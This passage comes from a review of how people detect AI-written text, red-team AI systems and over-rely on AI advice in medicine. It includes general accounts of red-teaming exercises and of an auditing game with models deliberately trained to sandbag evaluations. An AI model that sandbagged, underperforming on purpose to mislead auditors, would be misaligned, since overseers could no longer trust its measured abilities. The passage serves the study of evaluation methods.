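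An experiment in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. In it, 254 Czech speakers read 17 pairs of short texts, each with one human text and one by GPT-4o, and tried to pick the human one. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the right answer after every pair. They were right 65.1% of the time (a d′ of about 0.5), compared with 55.4% (about 0.2) for the others. General suspicion can't explain the difference, because every pair contained exactly one AI text.

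Feedback seems to have worked largely by correcting false beliefs. Participants without feedback tended to rely much more than those with it on the assumption that the more readable text was human. They also did worse the more confident they were, and were wrong more than half the time when completely certain. An evaluation team that picks its most confident members to look for AI text could therefore pick the wrong people.

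It is unclear why feedback helped here but not in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that the Czech participants could compare two texts side by side, while those in the earlier experiment judged one profile at a time. GPT-4o's style may also be more consistent than that of the older models that wrote the profiles.

### Whether the skill survives newer models

Russell and colleagues gave their five frequent users four more sets of 60 articles to test whether they could recognise other models' writing and attempts to disguise AI writing. The table shows the average results for individual readers and the hit rate of their majority vote.

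| AI articles written by | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hit rate of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 4% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 79% | 3% | 97% |
| o1-pro, instructed to sound human | 74% | 7% | 100% |

The majority vote hides how poorly one reader did on o1-pro. This reader caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of o1-pro's, and none of the o1-pro articles written to sound human. The reader had relied too much on informality as a sign of human writing, and the newer model could imitate it. Another reader, who had no experience with Claude and relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary, wrongly labeled 30% of the human articles in the Claude set as AI-generated. Knowing one system's habits can therefore mislead readers when the system changes, as it misled Turing test interrogators who took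 slang as a sign of a human.

o1-pro dates from late 2024, so these results can't show how well the same readers would do today. AI writing does still have recognisable features. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that the language model Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. Models also remained accurate on stories written after their training data ended. But a feature that a language model can detect may be invisible to a person.

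Recent experiments mostly suggest that people are poor at spotting AI text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026 and found accuracy reliably above 50% in only two of 24 results on text. This count is too pessimistic because the review based its margins of error on the number of readers and ignored how many texts each one judged. Two experienced assessors of applications to a physical therapy programme were right 97% and 99% of the time, but the review's method could not classify them as better than chance because there were only two. Most readers probably still do little better than guessing, while people who work closely with current models may do much better. Organisations that depend on such people should keep testing them on text from new models.

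### Human texts mistaken for AI

People looking for AI text may also wrongly accuse human writers. In May 2026, a writer faced accusations of using AI for a story published in *Granta*. The magazine asked Claude whether an AI had written the story and was widely mocked for it. Desai and colleagues recount that the writer was later cleared and went on to win the Commonwealth Short Story Prize.

If AI texts are rare, even a good reader can be wrong about most of the texts they flag as AI. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are by AI, and a reader catches 80% of the AI texts but wrongly flags 10% of the human ones. The reader then flags 80 AI texts and 90 human texts, so 53% of the flagged texts are human.

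The next table shows the percentage of accusations that would be false, calculated the same way, for different shares of AI text. It adds the two groups of readers from Russell and colleagues' first experiment.

| Reader | 1% AI texts | 10% AI texts | 50% AI texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example (80% hits, 10% false alarms) | 93% | 53% | 11% |
| Frequent users | 78% | 24% | 3% |
| Non-users | 99% | 89% | 48% |

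Most experiments use equal numbers of human and AI texts, so their results can make accusations look more likely to be correct than they would be where few people use AI. But in the master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied, 56% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one essay that was probably written mainly by AI. An accusation there would be more likely to be correct than one made a few years earlier, even if readers were no better at recognising AI.

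What readers are told about the share of AI texts also affects how many of their accusations are false. Suppose the reader in the example considers both kinds of mistake equally harmful and chooses the best cut-off for the share they have been given. If they correctly believe that 10% of the texts are by AI, they should catch 51% of these and accuse 2% of the human texts, so 24% of their accusations would be false. If the share is still 10% but someone tells them it is half, they should catch 86% of the AI texts but accuse 14% of the human ones, and 60% of their accusations would be false. Their sensitivity is the same in both cases. An organiser who exaggerates how common AI text is, perhaps to make evaluators pay attention, could therefore make most of their accusations wrong.

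Detection software can add to the problem. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes how quickly a teacher can turn a score such as "98% AI-generated" into an accusation, although it may be unclear what the percentage measures. It also cites a test of seven older detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. Newer software seems to be much better. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero flagged almost no application essays from before ChatGPT, and they saw no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often.

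Wrongly suspecting a writer of using AI can hurt them even if no one accuses them. The admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they thought were AI-written, and the gap remained after Isley and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the essay and whether an AI had really written it. This looks like overcorrection, and it would penalise applicants whose style resembles a chatbot's. However, the officers may have disliked an essay first and then suspected AI, as readers of poetry may do.

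### Warnings about deepfakes and labels on headlines

General warnings can make people doubt genuine material as well. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) tested warnings about deepfakes, which are realistic computer-generated videos of public figures saying things they never said. In two survey experiments, the warnings did not improve sensitivity, as people became no better at recognising manipulated videos. They did shift the criterion, making people more likely to believe that the videos they watched were fake, even when they were real.

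Labels on individual items can have a similar effect. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, found that an AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of news headlines whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had an effect about three times as large. Many readers seem to have taken the AI label to mean that an AI had produced the whole article without human supervision. A label that explained what the AI had done might therefore cause less unnecessary doubt.

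More detailed teaching may work better than a warning. In an article reprinted by The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher describes a study in which written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. But the teaching made people sharper only if the gains in spotting fakes exceeded any increase in doubt about genuine videos.

Deepfake warnings may also work less well than Nahar and colleagues' warning about false statements because they often give viewers a reason to doubt a video without a way to check it. Someone watching a politician make a plausible statement often has nothing to compare it with.

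## Red teams, who know they are testing an AI

*Red teaming* means trying to make an AI system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Red teamers usually know much more than readers who see an AI label, because organisers also tell them which rules the system should follow or which harms to look for. There is normally no blind team to compare them with. But organisers have given different testers different goals and instructions, and one group of researchers hid sound AI models among flawed ones to see whether testers would wrongly find fault with the sound ones.

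### How an exercise runs

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found no consensus on what AI red teaming should cover, how to organise it or how to judge the results. But anyone running an exercise with human testers has to recruit them, brief them, let them attack the system, record what happens and score it.

Five organisations submitted seven AI applications to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, according to the official report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). Any adult living in the United States could sign up for the red teaming in autumn 2024, and 457 people did, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). Other organisers recruit through contests. Gray Swan ran one with the UK's AI Security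 Institute and awarded cash prizes to 161 of the thousands of people who took part.

In the briefing, NIST (2025) told ARIA's red teamers that they would interact with "an AI application", without naming the model behind it. Their goal was to break its *guardrails*, the rules about what it may tell users. A TV guide was supposed to avoid plot spoilers, a meal planner to respect dietary restrictions, and a travel planner to stick to facts. An application also failed if it withheld information it was allowed to give. NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation* advised testers to study the guardrails first and to try situations the rules did not explicitly cover.

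Other organisers tell testers much less. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of which used human attackers. Some organisers named a single area of risk and listed its subcategories, while others never said what would count as harmful. In an early exercise that collected 38,961 attacks, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic asked people to make the AI "behave badly" and left the rest largely to their judgement.

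In Google DeepMind's *STAR* exercise (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 red teamers held 8,360 written conversations with a chatbot. In each one, they tried to get the chatbot to break one rule, decided when to stop, and then recorded whether they thought it had broken the rule. Two other people scored each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their reasons. If their scores were at least two points apart, a third person read both explanations and gave another score.

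### Red teamers and ordinary users

ARIA also asked ordinary users to learn about a TV series, plan a meal or plan a trip with the applications. Like the red teamers, they knew they were using an AI, so comparing the two groups shows the effect of trying to cause failures but not the effect of knowing that the system is an AI.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot's scores for three applications. The data came from questionnaires completed by 51 red teamers and 19 ordinary users, and from experts' annotations of 196 sessions. The table gives the experts' scores for two kinds of problem, from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier.

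| Problem | Application | Red teamers' sessions | Ordinary users' sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken guardrails | Travel planner | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| Broken guardrails | TV guide | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Broken guardrails | Meal planner | 4.24 | 2.50 |
| Outdated information | Travel planner | 3.18 | 2.81 |
| Outdated information | TV guide | 3.59 | 4.11 |
| Outdated information | Meal planner | 3.35 | 5.12 |

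Red teamers exposed more guardrail problems in all three applications, as they had been briefed to do. Ordinary users' sessions scored worse for outdated information in two of the three, perhaps because everyday questions depend more on current facts. These results fit the idea that people mostly find the failures they are looking for, but the evidence is weak because the pilot's scores have no uncertainty estimates and some come from very few sessions.

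The experts' scores for superfluous information look especially unreliable. They were about 7.4 for ordinary users and 4.7 for red teamers, and almost identical for all three applications. Three different applications are unlikely to have behaved so similarly, so the scores may mostly reflect how NIST processed a small number of annotations.

Ordinary users also seem to have missed some of the failures in their own sessions. The TV guide got a risk score of zero from their answers about spoilers, while experts scored the same group's sessions at 3.26 for broken guardrails. Part of the gap may be due to differences in the questions, since the experts also counted cases where the guide withheld information it should have given.

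Scripted tests sometimes exposed more guardrail problems than red teamers did. The meal planner scored 5.33 when testers ran a fixed script of eight questions, compared with 4.24 for the red teamers. Greenberg and colleagues warn that the high scores from scripted tests come from small samples, but routine questions about allergies and budgets may cover cases that red teamers overlook.

### Specific and open instructions

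A specific briefing could make testers miss problems it leaves out, but an open one could lead them all to probe the same familiar weaknesses. In STAR, the organisers gave red teamers a random combination of instructions for each conversation, including the rule to break, the kind of use to imitate and sometimes the demographic group to target. The red teamers chose the topic themselves.

Weidinger and colleagues compared the subjects of these conversations with those from two exercises that gave more open instructions, one run by Anthropic and the other a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They also included conversations that real users of a chatbot had flagged as unsatisfactory. They sorted up to 4,000 conversations from each source into 20 groups by subject. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

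| Source | Share in its own three commonest subjects | Share in the two commonest subjects of user complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 52% | 0.6% |
| DEF CON | 43% | 0.7% |
| STAR | 56% | 1.3% |
| User complaints | 55% | 44% |

Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open instructions do not produce broader coverage. By this measure, STAR's coverage was no broader, since its conversations were about as concentrated as Anthropic's. STAR's conversations concentrated on subjects its organisers had chosen, such as bias and medicine, while those in the open exercises concentrated on subjects their organisers had not specifically requested, such as malicious use and private information. Specific instructions seem to give organisers more control over which subjects people probe, but not to increase the range of subjects.

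The last column is more worrying. Two subjects, general advice and a mixture of software and image analysis, made up 44% of user complaints but about 1% of each red-teaming exercise. Red teams have good reasons to focus on serious harm, and many complaints may concern answers that were merely unhelpful. STAR's red teamers also could not upload files. Still, people who expect danger to look like hate speech or crime could easily miss a dangerous mistake in ordinary advice.

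These comparisons are not an experiment, because the exercises used different people and models. A proper test would randomly assign testers to an open or a specific briefing, give both groups the same model and amount of time, and count the distinct failures each group found.

Feffer and colleagues did vary the instructions experimentally, but used an AI as the attacker. They rewrote five real briefings to name a harm at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions, and tried each against five models. Another AI judged whether each attack succeeded. Across about 20,800 attacks, the success rate was 18.3% with the broadest instructions, 16.1% at the middle level and 17.3% with the most specific.

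The pattern also depended on the type of harm. More detailed instructions lowered the success rate for physical harm and for harm to people's autonomy, but the most detailed instructions worked best for psychological harm. For physical harm, this may be because well-guarded models refused requests that named a serious harm but answered vaguer ones.

Attacks succeeded more often when the briefing included examples (21.7% against 14.4%) and less often when it defined harm (15.1% against 18.7%). These differences are harder to interpret because they depend on only five original briefings, which differed in many other ways. People may also respond to a briefing differently from an AI attacker, because they can get bored, ignore instructions or follow up something odd that is unrelated to the briefing.

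A higher success rate does not necessarily mean better coverage, since an attacker may keep repeating one attack that works. Feffer and colleagues conclude, more modestly and convincingly, that an exercise cannot show that harms are absent if nobody told the testers to look for them.

### Sound models among the flawed ones

In an *auditing game*, one team gives an AI model a hidden flaw and another team, the auditors, tries to find it. In a game run by Marks and colleagues (2025), the auditors knew that the model had a flaw but not which one, so the game could not measure false alarms.

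Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, therefore included sound models. Two of the five models had the flaw, *sandbagging*, which means performing worse on a test than the model is able to. The other three were sound, but two of them had odd, harmless habits meant to attract suspicion. The auditors had 160 person-hours to examine the models, then another 80 in which they could also train them to see whether their performance improved. The table shows how likely the auditors thought each model was to be sandbagging.

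| Model | Truth | After the first phase | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Flawed | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Flawed | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the auditors had caught one of the two flawed models and wrongly faulted all three sound ones. They even wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. The percentages are probably exaggerated, because the rules for winning required at least 90% for flawed models and at most 50% for sound ones, but the verdicts are clear enough.

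Yew was a copy of a model that the auditors already had and knew to be sound, but it was disguised to look larger. The auditors found its ordinary mistakes suspicious, which Taylor and colleagues attribute to the auditors' expectation that a larger model would be more capable. The auditors also used an AI tool to read transcripts, and it treated Baobab's accuracy of 49.9% on one test as a possible sign of deliberate calibration because the score was so close to 50%. A much lower or higher score could also have looked suspicious, for other reasons.

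The auditors' expectations were only part of the problem. In an easier practice game, they were looking for the same flaw, yet they wrongly faulted none of the three sound models, which had no distracting habits, and caught one of the two flawed ones. They also did better once they had a better test. Training Cedar on a single correct answer greatly improved its scores, which finally exposed it, and similar evidence made the auditors less suspicious of Maple. They ran out of time to try this on Yew or on the task where Oak was underperforming.

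One team and five models are too few to give a reliable false-alarm rate. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would do as badly as the auditors did in the first phase, or worse, 19% of the time. The researchers had also designed the models to fool the auditors, so ordinary sound models should cause fewer false alarms. But without the three sound models, the first phase would have looked like a partial success, because the auditors found one of the two flaws.

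### Counting successes

Even when a red team finds real failures, its results can exaggerate how much it has learned. Weidinger and colleagues point out that open tasks can lead people to familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, especially if organisers reward failures that are easy to identify. Like any positive test strategy, probing for these weaknesses misses failures outside the tester's theory. A tester who finds one effective attack and tries 50 variations may report 50 successes, although a developer could fix them all with one change.

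The number of successes is also a poor measure of safety without the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems in a two-day exercise linked to ARIA. That is an impressive list of things to repair, but 139 successes in 500 attempts would suggest much weaker safety than 139 in 50,000.

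ARIA's questionnaire asked red teamers for both numbers, and their answers showed no sign that they exaggerated their success. On the pilot's ten-point scale, their reports of successful attacks scored 1.98, 3.13 and 1.89 for the three applications, lower than the experts' scores for broken guardrails. But the red teamers counted individual attacks, while the experts annotated conversations, which may include several failed attacks and one success. NIST also reports that, across the whole pilot, the experts answered "unable to determine" in 111 of their 741 judgements about whether an application had broken a guardrail.

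Automated scoring does not remove these difficulties. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 did not define harm and only five developed their own definition. They also applied eight automated scorers to the same 1,040 chatbot responses and compared their verdicts with a human annotator's, who judged 48 of the responses harmful. The table gives d′ and the criterion (c) for four of the scorers, calculated from the reported errors.

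| Scorer | Harmful responses caught | Other responses wrongly flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 of 48 | 27 of 992 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 of 48 | 20 of 992 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 of 48 | 6 of 992 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 of 48 | 45 of 992 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

OpenAI Moderation flagged 5.6% of responses as harmful, close to the annotator's 4.6%, but it missed most of the harmful ones. False alarms, many of them refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons, offset the misses. A red team's overall success rate can therefore look right even when most of the responses counted as successes are harmless.

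The annotator was one of the researchers, so their verdicts are only one possible standard. Some scorers also measure something different from what the annotator judged. For example, a search for refusal phrases shows whether the chatbot complied, but a compliant answer to a request for fake news can be a joke that would fool nobody.

### Keeping probing and scoring apart

One remedy is to let informed testers choose the attacks and have blind scorers judge the results. The testers can then use what they know about AI failures, while their hopes and theories have less influence on the verdict. Evidence that unblinded assessors bias the results of clinical trials supports blind scoring.

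STAR used separate scorers, but they knew which rule the red teamer had tried to break. This gave them a reason to look for that violation and pay less attention to others. Their agreement was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Some disagreed about whether a chatbot was at fault if the red teamer had forced or tricked it into a harmful answer. Knowing how an attack worked can therefore make a scorer more lenient as well as stricter.

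Organisers could mix red-team conversations with ordinary ones and ask scorers about every rule. They should hide the red teamer's goal and verdict from the scorers, but not the user's request. OpenAI Moderation's mistakes show the danger of removing too much, because it received only the chatbot's responses, without the questions. Blinding will be incomplete, since a scorer can often recognise an attack from the conversation. Blind scoring also cannot correct for one-sided questions, as Snyder and Swann's interviews showed.

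### Adding controls

Giving scorers sound answers written by careful experts would show how often they raise false alarms. Suppose scorers judge 12% of a chatbot's answers harmful. If they also judge 10% of the experts' answers to the same questions harmful, most of the chatbot's apparent failures may come from the scorers' strictness. The scorers should not know which answers are human-written, and the two sets should be similar in style, because otherwise the scorers' opinions of AI could create a difference between them.

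An unmodified model is a different kind of control. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, people attacked a plain language model and three kinds designed to behave better. This comparison can show whether safety measures make a model harder to break, but it cannot reveal false alarms because the plain model has flaws of its own. Yew could reveal them in the auditing game because the auditors already had good evidence that the original was not sandbagging.

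A few controls are not enough to estimate how often auditors fault sound models. If auditors wrongly fault all three sound models they test, the 95% confidence interval for their false-alarm rate is 29% to 100%, and if they fault none of the three, as in the practice game, it is 0% to 71%. Organisers can rarely prepare dozens of sound models, but they can easily add dozens of sound answers to the material that scorers read.

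### Varying the team

Kennedy and colleagues cite criticism that developers' own red teams are insufficiently blinded, rely too much on the developer's categories of harm and lack variety. Variety should help if testers have different ideas about where to look. Suppose a system has 100 kinds of failure and each tester finds 30. Two testers with identical ideas find 30 between them, but two whose findings are unrelated find 51 on average.

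Organisers have tried several ways to get this variety. A red-teaming challenge in Singapore tested for bias across nine countries and languages. NORC, an American research organisation, had people from outside the project team test THIA, an AI tool for health questions. They included non-technical staff who played ordinary users. But the test used 28 prompts, and if organisers fix the prompts in advance, testers' different backgrounds can improve only the scoring.

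A varied group of red teamers can become less varied when organisers select from it. For a follow-up to the ARIA event, organisers chose red teamers from its 30 highest scorers, which is a reasonable way to find skilled attackers. Kennedy and colleagues report that the team still had a broad range of backgrounds. But if most of the high scorers succeeded in the same way, the selection would favour one theory of how AI systems fail.

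STAR provides some direct evidence on variety. Half of the attacks aimed at a demographic group came from its own members, who were not significantly more successful than outsiders. Background mattered more in scoring. Members of the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of the relevant conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, not a significant difference.

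Weidinger and colleagues interpret the group members' judgements as more sensitive, and note that group members objected more often to indirect references. People who have experienced an insult may well recognise it when others do not. But group members could also have reported more harm because they had a lower threshold for calling a conversation harmful, and the study had no independent standard for deciding which conversations were.

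Organisers can also vary the briefings by giving some testers a list of harms, giving others an open task, and asking a third group just to use the system for something they need. An even easier safeguard is to ask red teamers whether they saw harmful results outside the scenario they were testing, as ARIA's questionnaire did.

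## Automation bias among people who check AI output

Red teamers set out to find failures, but most people who check AI output are trying to get something else done. A doctor with a full waiting room may welcome an AI's suggested diagnosis because it saves time. Knowing that the suggestion comes from an AI could then lead the doctor to check it less carefully.

Automation bias causes two kinds of mistake. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a pilot overlooks a fuel leak because no alarm has sounded. In an *error of commission*, a person follows the machine's wrong advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire alarm.

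Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it among doctors, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. A related problem is *complacency*, or poor monitoring of an automated system. For example, a chemical plant operator might stop checking a pressure reading that the controls have always kept steady. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Most experiments on AI advice give people only one task, so they may underestimate complacency in busy workplaces.

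Errors of omission are harder to study than errors of commission because they can't be traced to a piece of bad advice. Some evidence comes from software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* reports that Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the readings of 50 professionals who had examined 180 mammograms with and without such software. The software helped the 44 weaker readers catch 1.6 percentage points more of the relatively easy cancers, but the six best readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones with it (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7).

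The software had marked most of the easy cancers. If it missed more of the difficult ones, the best readers may have found the unmarked images reassuring. That explanation is tentative because the result depends on six readers and 15 cancers.

### Wrong advice in medical trials

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) as the clearest on automation bias. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

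In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI's marks. The table shows both sets of results, by reader experience, for the scans on which the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that was not there.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI mark |
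|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammogram figures exaggerate the harm because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones. Right suggestions probably helped some radiologists, so their accuracy without AI might have been below 80%. The brain-scan study compared wrong advice with no advice, but it had only about three readers at each level of experience.

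Experience protected people in both studies, whereas Povyakalo and colleagues found that software harmed the best readers' performance. The kind of error may explain the difference, because an expert can examine and dismiss a false mark but has nothing to examine when the software fails to mark something.

Doctors also miss errors in AI-drafted text. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Some errors were false statements and others were potentially harmful omissions. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited.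 All but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error, according to Medical Economics.

These figures imply that several doctors edited a faulty draft without fixing the error, so an organisation can't assume that someone who edited a draft has checked it. Three-quarters of the doctors thought the drafts were safe.

The way researchers score automation bias can also inflate the measured rate. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents saw incorrect AI interpretations of breast images. The researchers recorded automation bias whenever a resident's answer matched the AI's mistake, so they also counted residents who would have made the same mistake on their own.

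None of these trials shows the effect of telling people that advice comes from an AI, because all the participants who received advice already believed it did. The same is true of *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which compared doctors who could consult faulty AI recommendations with doctors who could consult sound ones. Such trials measure how much people rely on AI advice, but they can't show whether the same people would have followed a colleague's bad advice just as readily.

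### The same advice under an AI or a human label

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested this. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading X-rays. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from a chest X-ray, a short history and a suggested diagnosis. Six of the suggestions were right and two were wrong.

Human experts had prepared all the advice. The researchers told some doctors that it came from "CHEST-AI", a well-trained AI model, and others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. They described both sources as performing on par with experts.

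Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as coming from an AI (p = .001). The other doctors' ratings did not differ significantly. The radiologists lowered their ratings by about the same amount for right and wrong advice, so the label made them harsher without helping them identify the wrong advice.

The label also didn't significantly affect the accuracy of either group's diagnoses. Wrong advice misled many doctors whether they thought it came from CHEST-AI or Dr. Johnson. The next table combines the results for both labels. Its figures come from the reported differences in accuracy and the shares of doctors who rejected both, one or neither of the wrong suggestions. For d′, rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit and rejecting right advice as a false alarm.

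| Doctors | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 90% | 50% | 1.3 |
| Internal or emergency medicine | 75% | 38% | 0.4 |

Expertise therefore made a large difference to how well doctors distinguished good advice from bad, while the label had no detectable effect. But the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. For radiologists, the 95% confidence interval includes odds of a correct diagnosis about twice as high under one label as under the other.

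Gaube and colleagues also distinguish "critical" doctors, who rejected both wrong suggestions, from "susceptible" ones, who rejected neither. Each group included about 28% of the radiologists. That split is weak evidence for two types of doctor, because if every radiologist had an independent 50% chance of rejecting each wrong suggestion, 25% would have rejected both and 25% neither.

The descriptions may have weakened the label's effect. A doctor who is told that an AI performs as well as an expert has little reason to treat its advice differently, whereas someone who sees only "AI-generated" has to rely on their own opinion of AI. The experiment also had no group that received the advice without a stated source, so it can't show whether either label has a different effect from no label.

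A follow-up did not reproduce the radiologists' lower ratings of AI advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) analysed six cases diagnosed by 222 doctors, again with advice labelled as an AI's or a radiologist's. Radiologists rated advice labelled as an AI's 0.02 points higher and the other doctors rated it 0.04 points lower, both negligible differences.

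Doctors were also more accurate with the AI label, by 3.2 percentage points among radiologists and 4.2 among other doctors. Neither difference was significant on its own, but the main analysis, which combined both groups, found an effect. All the advice in this experiment was right, so a label that only made doctors more willing to accept advice would also have raised their accuracy. Radiologists who saw the AI label were more confident in their diagnoses, which would be a problem if the advice were wrong.

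van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, give a more detailed picture of what the label does. In two experiments, each with 46 people recruited online, participants looked at X-rays of limbs and quickly agreed or disagreed with advice about whether a bone was broken. The advice was right in roughly 60% to 65% of cases. Everyone did one block of trials with advice labelled "AI" and one with advice supposedly from people, who were other participants in the first experiment and trained radiologists in the second.

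People spent slightly longer on AI advice, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. In the first, they accepted 82% of correct advice and 26% of wrong advice, and the label had no detectable effect. In the second, when the advice correctly said that a bone was not broken, they accepted it 88% of the time from the AI and 92% of the time from radiologists. This small difference is overcorrection, because the advice they rejected was correct.

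The researchers fitted a model in which evidence for "agree" and "disagree" builds up until one answer has enough to reach its threshold. The thresholds were generally a little higher when the advice was labelled as AI. Raising both thresholds, unlike shifting the criterion, makes people more careful whichever answer they give. The label did not affect how fast evidence built up, so people seemed to take more time over the AI's advice without getting more out of the X-ray.

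People also had a general preference for agreeing, which was 5 to 30 times as large as the effect of the label. Much of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a readiness to accept advice from anyone. If so, hiding that advice comes from an AI would do little to stop people from following its mistakes.

### What makes people trust too much or too little

People's general opinions of AI poorly predict whether its errors will mislead them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the doctors gave those patients more doses, regardless of the doctors' attitudes to AI or how reliable they thought the system was. Gaube and colleagues (2021) found that none of the characteristics they measured, including attitudes to AI, predicted who would follow wrong advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on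 AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, how much dermatologists enjoyed difficult thinking did not significantly influence their reliance on the AI.

Vicente and Matute found that people who followed more of an AI's bad advice trusted medical AI more. But they asked about trust after the task, so people who had relied on the AI may have reported more trust to justify relying on it.

The task seems to matter more. Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, cite research in which reliance on AI advice depended heavily on the task. They also describe Qin and colleagues' framework, in which people prefer an algorithm to a person only if they think the algorithm is more capable and see no need for personal treatment. The framework does not always give a clear prediction. For example, forecasting a sports result relies on data and needs little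 personal treatment, but people may still think a human expert is more capable because sport is emotional.

In Gaube and colleagues' 2021 experiment, wrong advice was especially harmful on difficult X-rays, where the problem was in a place that readers often overlook, such as behind the heart. These are also the cases where a doctor most needs a second opinion.

A system's early performance can affect how much people trust it. Dratsch and colleagues therefore began with ten correct suggestions, and Vicente and Matute kept errors out of the first ten trials so that people would not lose trust immediately. Earlier research they cite found that people who see an AI fail at the start follow its advice less, but may then become too reluctant to use it. An evaluator could relax too soon if the first few checks happen to find no errors, or fault sound output later after finding several errors early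 on.

Noticing an AI's errors isn't enough to stop people from following them. Vicente and Matute asked participants how often their AI had been wrong. The group told nothing about its accuracy gave the closest estimate, an average of 22% when the true figure was 17%, but also followed its bad advice most often.

Workload can make people rely on AI output more or less. Four-fifths of the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study said that the drafts reduced their mental workload, which is also a reason to read the drafts less carefully. But AI output can also create work. At a health system in New York, 75 healthcare professionals used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The AI drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no response. Many of the drafts may therefore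 have been unnecessary, so the low use is only weak evidence of distrust.

### Warnings and stated error rates

A warning might help if people follow bad advice because they don't check it. Vicente and Matute cite older research, including Parasuraman and Manzey's review, as evidence that telling people about a system's errors may make them check more without clearly protecting their decisions. Vicente and Matute's own three experiments are more encouraging.

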